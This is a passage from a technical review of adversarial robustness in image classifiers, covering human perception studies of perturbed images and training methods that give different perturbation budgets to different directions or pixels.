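| $\delta_{\mathrm M}$ | The average of the weak features | For models only | A new network learns the correct classes from the perturbations |
| $\delta_0$ | Differences among the weak features that leave their average unchanged | None | A new network learns nothing about the correct classes from them |

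In the example with 10,000 weak features, the attack that subtracts $0.06y$ everywhere has a squared length of 0.0036 in $\delta_{\mathrm H}$, 36 in $\delta_{\mathrm M}$ and zero in $\delta_0$. Nakkiran's attacks appear to lie mostly in $\delta_0$. Standard attacks on image networks mix $\delta_{\mathrm M}$ and $\delta_0$. The shares found by He and colleagues don't determine the proportions of this mix, because a shared weakness isn't necessarily a predictive feature.

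Non-robust features differ somewhat from signal that only models use, because robustness depends on the norm and the radius, while human use depends on what people notice and consider relevant. The blue background in most photographs of planes, for example, can survive a small attack and help a network to recognise planes, but a person would not call a dog a plane because the background was blue. People may also rely on a fine detail that a small attack can remove. As in the two-way split, the assignment also depends on whether the noise is isotropic.

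A classifier loses no accuracy on natural data by ignoring directions without class information. If it also ignores the signal that only models use, its accuracy in the example falls from 99.95% to 95%, although people would consider both kinds of change irrelevant.

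## Whether people notice large changes along the signal

Researchers who call a perturbation imperceptible may mean that viewers can't tell the image has been altered, that viewers would still give it the same label, or that viewers' judgement doesn't shift even slightly, as it would if a dog looked a little more like a cat but was still recognizably a dog. A perturbation stops being consistent only when the label changes, whether or not anyone sees the alteration.

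Whether a change alters the label and whether it is detectable can have opposite answers in the simple model from earlier, which has a signal of $+6$ or $-6$ in the first coordinate and noise of standard deviation 1 in the other 999. Moving an input of class $+1$ by $-12$ along the signal produces an ordinary input of class $-1$, so nobody could tell from the new input alone that an attacker had changed it. A move of the same length in the noise directions preserves the label but adds about 144 to the squared length of the noise. That squared length is normally about 999, with a standard deviation of about 45, so the altered input stands out.

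A move of 6 along the signal puts the first coordinate at zero, where no natural input lies, so the result looks unnatural and belongs to neither class. A viewer who doesn't have the original may therefore spot a signal change most easily when it is half complete. The full move of 12 is obvious when the original and the changed input are side by side.

### Digits that change class within the budget

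*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reports an early study in which 349 online participants viewed handwritten digits, some altered to fool a network. Participants could still read most altered digits when the attack changed up to about 14% of the pixels (112 of 784), but recognition dropped sharply beyond that.

An attacker who chooses pixels to change the digit needs to alter far fewer of them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues needed a median of 25 to create invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true class changes but the network's prediction stays the same. For each digit, they searched the images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used the difference between the two images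 as the perturbation. To keep the change small in the $\ell_0$ version, they grouped the changed pixels into clusters and tried applying only some of the clusters. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. On 98 of 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same label. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a new label. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded and, when they did, how often two networks gave the same new label as the evaluators.

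| Automated attack | Digits with a new human label | Ordinary network agrees | Network trained at $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The customary $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 was enough to change the class of about a fifth of the digits. The alterations made by hand succeeded on 26% of digits at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, so the automated search missed many possible changes. (The paper's breakdown of the $\ell_0$ results adds up to 107 images instead of 100, so the 55% may be slightly off.)

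The robust network did worse than the ordinary one in every row. Only the middle row tests it within the budget it was trained for, and there it gave the outdated label or another wrong one every time. The numbers are small, since 33% of the 21 successful images is 7. But the same pattern appeared across networks trained at different radii, where those trained with larger budgets agreed less with people. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than an ordinary network.

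Proving that a network is robust does not prevent this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to stay at least 87% accurate under any $\ell_\infty$ change up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but it relies on the assumption that the original label stays right for every change within the budget.

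Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network can miss changes of class and still do well on test images if it relies on a feature that is more robust than the one people use. Suppose the true class depends on the sign of one coordinate, which is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. A second coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and has almost nothing to do with the class in general, but nearly always matches the class in a tidied-up dataset. A classifier that reads only the second coordinate withstands $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.99, although a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the true class. It still does well on the test set, which has been tidied in the same way. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a feature, because it helps to identify 8s and survives changes of 0.4.

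Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, though still less than an ordinary network did. Replacing the $\ell_p$ norm with a better distance is also difficult. Finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself, because with such a distance one could classify any image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

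### Photographs that no longer match their labels

On CIFAR-10, ordinary attacks can unintentionally change an image's class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 73.71% of the test images correctly at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled each of the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the originals.

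An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they clearly show an object of the wrong class. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object. In the simple model, the deceptive images resemble complete moves along the signal and the ambiguous ones resemble half-complete moves, although the raters did not say whether the images looked altered.

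Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly. The estimate assumes that they would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images the network got right, and it implies that they labelled about 64% of the others correctly. Accuracy on those other images was 25% lower after the attack than before it, so the raters must also have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. The attack accounts for roughly two thirds of the estimated human error, and the rest comes from photographs that were already hard to label, some of which are difficult for anyone at 32 by 32 pixels.

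The human figure of 90% matches a separate prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of networks of many sizes, trained on datasets of different sizes and quality. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data of ideal quality. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that invalid images limit what any network can achieve. The match is suggestive, but the curves extend far beyond any network that the team trained, and the human figure relies on three people who knew the project. The attacks also targeted the network, and an attack designed to mislead people might lower the human figure further.

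Networks are still well below this ceiling. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust model classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack at 8/255 and 93.6% without an attack. Invalid images cannot explain the gap between networks and people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed these images from the test, their network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at 17 points.

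### How often people spot an alteration

The 2025 trial mentioned earlier, from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people can see that an image has been altered. Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and asked each to judge 50 bird images of 224 by 224 pixels. The images were ten photographs in five versions each, one unaltered and four attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, participants saw examples of unaltered images and of images attacked at 1/255 and 8/255.

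Participants almost always missed the changes at 1/255, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Since four fifths of the images were attacked, someone who guessed "altered" 80% of the time would have scored the same at 8/255, but would also have scored 80% at 1/255. The steep rise with the budget shows that participants were responding to what they saw.

The conditions probably made detection easier than it would be in daily life. Participants knew what to look for, and because each photograph appeared in five versions, they could compare an image with a version they remembered. Redgrave and Czajka report no screen size, viewing distance or time limit, all of which affect whether faint patterns are visible. Their attacks could also change the image in any direction, so the trial doesn't show how visible a change along the signal would be.

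An earlier survey may be consistent with this finding. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and attacked images and rated the difference as 1 (not visible), 2 (visible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for budgets of up to 8 brightness levels and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32. An average below 2 can still mean that most people saw a difference. For example, if 80% of viewers answered 2 and the rest answered 1, the average would be 1.8.

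People detect altered images more often when they can compare them with the originals. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), which tested many kinds of attack, people detected 75.9% of altered images when they saw them next to the originals and 62.2% when they saw them alone. For attacks that add noise-like perturbations, the rates were 62.0% and 49.4%. The difference would probably be much larger for a change that turns an image into a natural example of another class, because everyone would notice the change next to the original, while the altered image alone might show no sign of tampering.

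### Slight shifts in judgement

A perturbation that doesn't change an image's label can still influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built attacks against ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input to imitate the human eye. They allowed visible changes of 32 brightness levels. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that interrupted further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

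Elsayed and colleagues also added the perturbation upside down, to check that it did more than degrade the image. Flipping it preserves its size and texture but breaks its relation to the photograph. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more mistakes with the original version. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane. They chose the class the attack favoured more often than they would have by chance.

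Elsayed and colleagues reported that people with unlimited time generally still gave the correct label, and therefore concluded that they had fooled the viewers without changing the true class. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) repeated the cat-and-dog test with no time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and still found some effect, with error rates of 13.5% for the attack and 8.9% for its upside-down version. They accept that such large perturbations may work partly by hiding important details of the animal.

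Their main experiments used changes of 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, with 396 participants, the attack pushed one version towards that class, and the other version contained a mirror image of the same perturbation. In another, with 389 participants, the attack pushed the two versions towards different classes, and the question was which looked more like a cat in some trials and which looked more like a truck in others. Participants' choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking the cleaner or more distorted image.

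These shifts were small. At 2 levels, participants in the second of these experiments chose the option the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network the attack had not targeted. When participants labelled single images, they made few errors even at 16 levels. So the perturbations contained some information that people use, but much too little to outweigh the visible object.

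Forced choices can make people and networks look more alike than they are. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that networks give to many kinds of fooling images, including some that resemble television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of this agreement to participants guessing from colours and other superficial features when they have only a few answers to choose from. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about two classes on the same pair of images, but a trace of the right colour could still guide the choice.

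### Large changes found by robust networks

People's judgement can change completely when the perturbation comes from a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked one ordinary and three adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, using the same starting photographs for each. Then 119 people saw the altered images for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine kinds of animal.

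With an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, perturbations from one of the robust networks made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. Perturbations from the ordinary network with the same budget had very little effect, and random changes of that length don't usually disturb recognition either. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short exposure doesn't explain this result, though it might explain the result of Elsayed and colleagues' experiment.

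Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people towards a chosen category. At the same budget, participants picked the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending the photograph with a real image of the intended animal, within that budget, did not work at all, probably because most of the difference between two photographs is unrelated to the animal's class.

A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two photographs in this dataset, but larger than the usual budgets. Each image has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 30 changes each value by about 20 brightness levels on average. The longest perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 has length 12. The 90% figure therefore does not apply to standard tests on photographs of this size, although Bartoldson and colleagues found changes of class at 8/255 in much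 smaller images.

Adversarially trained networks rely less on non-robust features, so an attack on one has to change signal closer to what people use. This would explain why the attack also works on people. But Gaziv and colleagues did not divide their perturbations into components, so we can't tell how much of the budget lay along the human signal. They also asked participants only for a category, and someone who saw a frog in what had been a picture of a dog may still have noticed something odd.

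### Comparing signal and orthogonal changes of equal length

None of these experiments makes signal and orthogonal changes of equal length to the same images and tests both detection and labelling. Gaziv and colleagues come closest, but an ordinary network's attack isn't purely orthogonal and a robust network's attack isn't purely signal. The flipped controls match the size of the attack but don't control for overlap with the signal. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two photographs. In one, an $\ell_2$ change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while a random change of the same length is invisible. They chose these examples by hand and did not test viewers on them.

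A direct comparison would need a signal direction for every image. For a digit $x$, the method of Tramèr and colleagues supplies one, namely the direction $u$ from $x$ to the closest aligned image of another digit. For photographs, a robust network could propose the direction, and a separate group of people could confirm that following it changes the label. The matching orthogonal direction should have a similar texture, because people see some patterns more easily than others. One could take a mirror image $f$ of the signal change, remove its overlap with $u$ and rescale it to length 1:

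$$v=\frac{f-\langle f,u\rangle u}{\|f-\langle f,u\rangle u\|_2}.$$

Each photograph would then have the versions $x$, $x+tu$ and $x+tv$ at several lengths $t$. Clipping could shorten one change more than the other. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this by reducing the contrast of their images in advance, which would work here too. Including other orthogonal directions, such as random noise and a turn of the animal's head, would also help, since a single $v$ might be unusually visible.

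A different group of participants should answer each question, and no one should see two versions of the same photograph except in a side-by-side test. One group would label single images, with "something else" as a possible answer. Another would say whether a single image looked altered, with half of the images unaltered. A third could follow the procedure in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, in which Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed people two images in sequence and asked whether they were completely identical. They balanced the trials so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, and they showed two obviously different images in every tenth trial to check that participants were paying attention.

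The analysis has to allow for false alarms. A standard measure is

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of altered images that people call altered, $F$ is the share of unaltered images that they call altered, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A detection rate of 80% gives $d'=1.68$ if the false-alarm rate is 20%, but only 0.59 if it is 60%.

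For single images, the simple model predicts that $d'$ will rise steadily as an orthogonal change grows, while the label stays the same. As a signal change grows, $d'$ should rise at first, then fall once the image looks like a normal member of the other class. For digits, this fall is almost certain, because the final image is a real digit, slightly shifted or rotated. For photographs, whether $d'$ falls is an open question, because a change that turns a dog into a frog may leave visible traces however large it is.

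A study of this kind could be fairly small if it looked only for large effects. For an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 60% from one of 50% at the 5% significance level, it would need about 390 independent judgements per condition. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52%, like the one at 2 brightness levels, takes about 4,900 judgements in a single condition, and more if each person contributes many of them.

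## Training with different budgets for different directions

Training with one radius treats a change of a given length as equally dangerous in every direction. It can therefore fail to reduce the weight on noise relative to signal. In the linear example of Clarysse and colleagues, with a signal of length 6 and 50 training examples, training against an $\ell_2$ attacker leaves the signal and noise weights in the ratio 6 to 4.47, the same as ordinary training.

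If the training attacker can move inputs only in the noise directions, by up to $\varepsilon_n$, the accidental margin from the noise shrinks from 4.47 to $4.47-\varepsilon_n$. The signal's length is unchanged, so the ratio becomes $6:(4.47-\varepsilon_n)$. The table shows the robust error against a test-time attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5 in any direction.

| Attacker during training | Angle between weights and signal | Robust error |
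|---|---|---|
| Signal only, budget 4.5 | 71° | 99.7% |
| Any direction, budget 4.5 | 37° | 30% |
| Noise only, budget 2 | 22° | 0.3% |
| Noise only, budget 4.47 or more | 0° | 0% |

The noise budget can be arbitrarily large, because changes in the noise directions do not alter the class. A budget of 6 along the signal would allow a perturbation to erase the class. Real images have no labelled signal direction, and the methods below differ mainly in what they use instead.

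### Changes that would alter a person's label

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) divides the ball around an image into an oracle-invariant set, where a person would still give the original label, and an oracle-sensitive set, where a person would give a different one. Ideally, a network gives the same label as the person in both sets.

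Addepalli and colleagues treat all changes up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as oracle-invariant, meaning that they leave the image's true class unchanged, although Bartoldson and colleagues later found that some changes at that radius do alter the class. Addepalli and colleagues target 16/255, where some changes alter the class and others do not. Ordinary adversarial training works poorly at this radius. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 cut a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%. With TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, the larger radius even lowered accuracy under attack at 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%. Addepalli and colleagues attribute these problems to a conflict in the training objective, which requires the network to answer "frog" for an image that has started to look like a deer.

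They make two observations about the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. An ordinary classifier relies on the weak features, which people ignore, so an attack on it changes those features and the result is oracle-invariant. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, which people also use, so an attack on it changes that feature and the result is oracle-sensitive. The second observation describes the direction of the attack better than its outcome, because the budget also has to be large for people's labels to change. At the budget in the earlier example, the strong feature moves too little to change anyone's label. Gaziv and colleagues used a large budget when they changed people's answers with robust networks.

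These observations let Addepalli and colleagues train without asking people to label attacked images. They use large attacks on the network itself as oracle-sensitive examples. For oracle-invariant examples, they maximise

$$L(x+\delta,\,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta),$$

where LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing a network's internal responses to them. They argue that some value of $\lambda$ always makes the result oracle-invariant, but the argument lets $\lambda$ grow without limit, at which point the attack hardly changes the image. In practice, they settled on 1, partly by inspecting examples.

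The training radius grows over time. Up to 12/255, every attacked image has to produce the same prediction as its clean version. From 12/255 to 16/255, training alternates between the two kinds of example. Oracle-invariant images still have to match the clean prediction. For oracle-sensitive images, the target is a mixture,

$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta),$$

where $f$ gives the network's class probabilities, $\hat\delta$ is an attack with a radius of at least 16/255, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.8. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.2 on the attacked one, the target is 0.76. Even at the end of training, then, the network only has to lower its confidence slightly.

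The main baseline is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights during training. The table shows accuracy with AWP and then with oracle-aligned training. AutoAttack could use the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball. The smaller and larger radii are 8/255 and 16/255, except on SVHN, where they are 4/255 and 12/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean | AutoAttack, smaller radius | AutoAttack, larger radius |
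|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.5% → 80.2% | 49.9% → 50.9% | 19.2% → 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.4% → 85.3% | 56.2% → 58.0% | 23.1% → 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.7% → 65.7% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 11.0% → 12.0% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 91.9% → 94.6% | 75.7% → 78.0% | 30.3% → 33.6% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 82.7% → 83.0% | 57.4% → 59.3% | 28.9% → 31.8% |

The gains hold under a strong attack on the whole ball, but treating the two kinds of change separately doesn't explain all of them. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both special steps from the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 training, accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%. Clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2%, and accuracy under attack at 8/255 fell by 0.9 points. The special steps therefore raise clean accuracy but somewhat reduce robustness at the large radius. The improvement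 over AWP at 16/255 must come from the rest of the method, such as the growing radius. Removing the steps also slightly raised accuracy under Square, a random-search attack that Addepalli and colleagues use to test oracle-invariant changes.

Plain adversarial training at 16/255 had still higher accuracy under the gradient attack, 26.7%, and its clean accuracy was 64.9%. But some of the extra accuracy under attack may come from images whose class the attack has changed, so that a person would disagree with the network's label.

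The radius at which labels change also varies between images. Addepalli and colleagues suggest, based on examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, that low-contrast images change class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. Their method outperformed AWP by a larger margin on high-contrast images, where more of the attacks should be oracle-invariant.

### Opposite choices about which pixels to protect

Other methods set the radius pixel by pixel. Pixel-reweighted training (PART) keeps the full radius in the regions that most influence the network and lowers it elsewhere. Salient-information-preserving training (SIP-AT) allows no change in the regions that matter for the class and keeps the full radius elsewhere. Of the two, only SIP-AT resembles the noise-only attacker in the linear example.

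In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first tested whether it matters which part of an image gets a smaller perturbation radius. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 6/255 in one quarter of the image and 12/255 in the rest. Moving the smaller radius from the bottom right to the upper left kept the total budget the same but raised clean accuracy from 76.8% to 78.0% and accuracy under a 20-step attack from 46.8% to 47.7%.

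PART starts with 20 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. It then finds the important image regions with GradCAM, which scores how much each region contributes to the network's answer. These regions keep a radius of 8/255, while the radius elsewhere drops to 7/255. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.4%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 41.6% to 41.7%. Clean accuracy rose by 2.1 points on SVHN and 1.4 on TinyImagenet-200, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about 0.2 points on both. Under an attack designed against PART, with radii of 12/255 in the important regions and 8/255 elsewhere, PART was as accurate as ordinary adversarial training.

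PART keeps its robustness under these tests, but a slightly smaller radius everywhere might have worked as well. In Addepalli and colleagues' experiments, lowering the radius of ordinary adversarial training from 10/255 to 8/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points, or about 0.9 points per 1/255, and hardly changed accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. PART's gain in clean accuracy over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is about the same size. Its results with TRADES are harder to explain this way, since clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points and accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, by 0.9 points.

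Redgrave and Czajka tested SIP-AT and re-ran PART in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which also reported the human detection trial. SIP-AT multiplies each training perturbation by a mask that is zero in salient regions. For the bird photographs, one set of masks came from human outlines of the birds. The other set came from an adversarially trained network and covered the smallest set of pixels that accounted for half of the network's gradient. At test time, AutoAttack could change every pixel.

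Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary adversarial training | PART | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.4% / 28.4% | 80.0% / 34.9% | 82.3% / 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 83.9% / 45.5% | 78.5% / 33.8% | 86.1% / 36.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.0% / 14.8% | 52.9% / 14.5% | 59.0% / 11.8% |
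| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 57.4% / 17.2% | 51.8% / 14.8% | 63.9% / 13.0% |
| Birds, ResNet50, human masks | 34.6% / 4.6% | 46.7% / 4.2% | 52.3% / 5.0% |
| Birds, ResNet50, computed masks | 34.6% / 4.6% | 46.7% / 4.2% | 57.2% / 1.6% |

SIP-AT raised clean accuracy every time but often lowered robustness at 8/255, for example by nine points on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. It did better against smaller perturbations, beating ordinary adversarial training on the same network by 1.2 points at 1/255 and matching it at 2/255.

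The re-run of PART does not reproduce the original result of higher clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. PART gained more than six points under attack on one CIFAR-10 network and lost almost 12 on the other. The large gains on ResNet-18 for both methods may partly reflect a weak baseline. Ordinary adversarial training reached only 28.4% on that network. With the same type of network, attack and radius, it reached 41.6% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 48.6% in Addepalli and colleagues'.

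The computed masks cover the pixels to which a network is most sensitive, so training never penalises weight on those pixels, and an attacker is free to change them at test time. Human outlines avoid part of this problem, and the bird networks trained with them withstood three times as many attacks at 8/255. But both kinds of mask select regions of an image, not directions of perturbation. SIP-AT therefore leaves the network just as exposed to faint static on a bird's wing as to a change in the wing's markings, even though the static does not make the bird look like another species.

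Friendly adversarial training, which uses no masks and trains on mild attacks that only just cause an error, did slightly better on the bird images. It reached 53.2% clean accuracy and 5.6% under AutoAttack on the same ResNet50. It also beat SIP-AT with human masks on both measures on a second network.

### Choosing examples by their tangential component

Tangent-direction training (TART) sets a limit for each example instead of each pixel. Yi, Lai and Li (2026) argue in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* that training against attacks with a large component perpendicular to the data manifold distorts the decision boundary and reduces clean accuracy. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* instead favoured training against perpendicular attacks.

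Like Shamir and colleagues, Yi and colleagues estimate the manifold with an autoencoder, which here compresses each CIFAR-10 image into 128 numbers. For each number, principal component analysis gives the main direction in which the image changes as that number varies. The 128 directions span an estimated tangent plane. If they form the columns of a matrix $A$, the tangential component of a perturbation $\delta$ has length

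$$\|A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top\delta\|_2.$$

In each training batch, Yi and colleagues attack every image at 8/255 and compare the lengths of the perturbations' tangential components. They keep the perturbations for the half of the batch with the larger tangential components and use clean images for the other half. The remaining perturbations still point mostly off the manifold. When they attacked an ordinary network, the average angle between a perturbation and the tangent plane was 74 degrees, which means only about 8% of the perturbation's squared length was in the plane. Even at the smallest angle, 57 degrees, only 30% was.

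Compared with ordinary adversarial training, training with different budgets for different directions raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 83.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 35.9% to 36.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, with a radius of 0.01, clean accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.2%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 25.3% to 25.1%. Both tests allowed attacks in any direction, so clean accuracy improved without a noticeable loss of robustness.

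The gain in clean accuracy may come from the clean images rather than the tangential component. Half of each batch is now clean, which should help clean accuracy whichever half it is. When Yi and colleagues attacked 75% of each batch instead of 50%, clean accuracy was 82.1%, which is consistent with this explanation. The natural comparison would be to attack a randomly chosen half of each batch.

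The theoretical argument doesn't settle this either. It bounds the difference between the error on clean data and the error on training data by four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 1 when the distributions do not overlap, as happens when every attack moves its image off the manifold. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because error rates cannot differ by more than 1. Leaving half of the images clean lowers the bound to 2, which is still uninformative, and the bound is the same whichever half stays clean.

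A test on synthetic data gives better support. Yi and colleagues placed data on a hemisphere, where they knew the tangent planes exactly, and compared TART with its reverse, which attacks the examples with the smallest tangential components. TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in all 18 settings. For example, with 100 dimensions, four classes and a budget of 0.05, TART had 93.5% clean accuracy and 48.1% robust accuracy, while the reverse had 87.9% and 43.9%.

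It is less certain that this carries over to strong image classifiers. Yi and colleagues computed the tangent planes in advance, so they could not use random crops and flips, which would change the planes. Their baseline reached 35.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 20 points below the 56.2% that AWP reached with a similar network in Addepalli and colleagues' experiments.

### When equal protection works

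Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, calculate how the choice of budgets affects a linear classifier. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and a fixed vector $w^\star$ determines the labels. In the noiseless case, $y$ is the sign of $\langle w^\star,x\rangle$. The attacker may use any perturbation with $\delta^\top V^{-1}\delta\le\varepsilon^2$, which allows larger changes in directions where the matrix $V$ is larger. Training prepares for another set of the same form, with a matrix $D$ and a budget $\varepsilon_t$. Its effect is to reduce each training margin by

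$$\varepsilon_t\sqrt{w^\top D w/d},$$

which works as a penalty on the learned weights $w$, heavier in the directions that $D$ protects more.

Tanner and colleagues adapt the measures of Ilyas and colleagues to this model, defining usefulness and robustness as

$$\mathcal U=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\mathbb E\big[y\langle w^\star,x\rangle\big],\qquad
\mathcal R=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\langle w^\star,x+\delta\rangle\Big]=\mathcal U-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{w^{\star\top}Vw^\star}{d}} .$$

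They also apply both measures to blocks of features, where every feature in a block has the same variance. Suppose a high-variance block contributes 9 to the variance of $\langle w^\star,x\rangle/\sqrt d$ and a low-variance block contributes 1. Both blocks have the same number of features and true weights of the same size, scaled so that an attack with $\varepsilon=0.5$ lowers either block's score by 0.5. The high-variance block has a usefulness of 2.27 and a robustness of 1.77. The low-variance block has a usefulness of 0.25 and a robustness of −0.25, which makes it a useful non-robust feature.

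Their main theorem gives exact error rates when the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow in proportion. Without label noise, the clean error is

$$\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{w^{\star\top}\Sigma w}{\sqrt{(w^{\star\top}\Sigma w^\star)(w^\top\Sigma w)}},$$

which depends only on how well the learned weights line up with the true ones. The robust error adds the correctly classified inputs that lie within the attacker's reach. Their share also depends on $\sqrt{w^\top Vw/w^\top\Sigma w}$, the strength of the attack relative to the natural variation in the classifier's output. With a single block, this ratio is the same for all weights. Tanner and colleagues find that with plenty of data, every kind of adversarial training then performs equally well. Only when features differ does it matter which ones the training protects.

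Defending some directions reportedly reduces accuracy, while defending others does not. Both cases can arise with two features, one with variance 9 and the other with variance 1, and an attack budget of 0.5. Suppose ordinary training gives the features equal weights, and a defence halves the weight on the lower-variance one.

| True weights | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0% → 5.0% | 17.7% → 15.3% |
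| (1, 0) | 10.2% → 5.3% | 21.4% → 15.5% |

Defending the quiet feature improves robustness but lowers accuracy when the feature helps determine the label. If the feature's weight comes only from sampling error, defending it improves both, as noise-only training did in the linear example.

Tanner and colleagues also conclude that defending non-robust features is worthwhile and that uniform protection is inherently effective. The likely reason is a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the data's natural variation, which Ilyas and colleagues described. A change of 0.5 is a sixth of a standard deviation for the loud feature and half of one for the quiet feature. Uniform training therefore has the strongest effect on the feature that is easiest to attack, without having to identify it first. PART and SIP-AT have to identify the important regions, and the results with computed bird masks show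 how harmful a poor choice can be.

This is a good argument against reducing protection on a guess, but a weaker one against exempting attacks that change an input's true class. Robust error in this model is measured against the original label, even when an attack moves an input across the true boundary. With true weights of $(1,\,1)$, the classifier is perfect before the defence, and its 17.7% robust error comes entirely from inputs whose true class the attack has changed. If those attacks did not count, its robust error would be zero, while the defended classifier's would be at least 5.0%.

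## Which attack settings deserve study

As the last example showed, whether a defence helps can depend on which attacks we consider. The main settings differ in whether the change along the signal stays below the label-change radius and whether people can see the orthogonal change.

| | Orthogonal change invisible | Orthogonal change visible |
|---|---|---|
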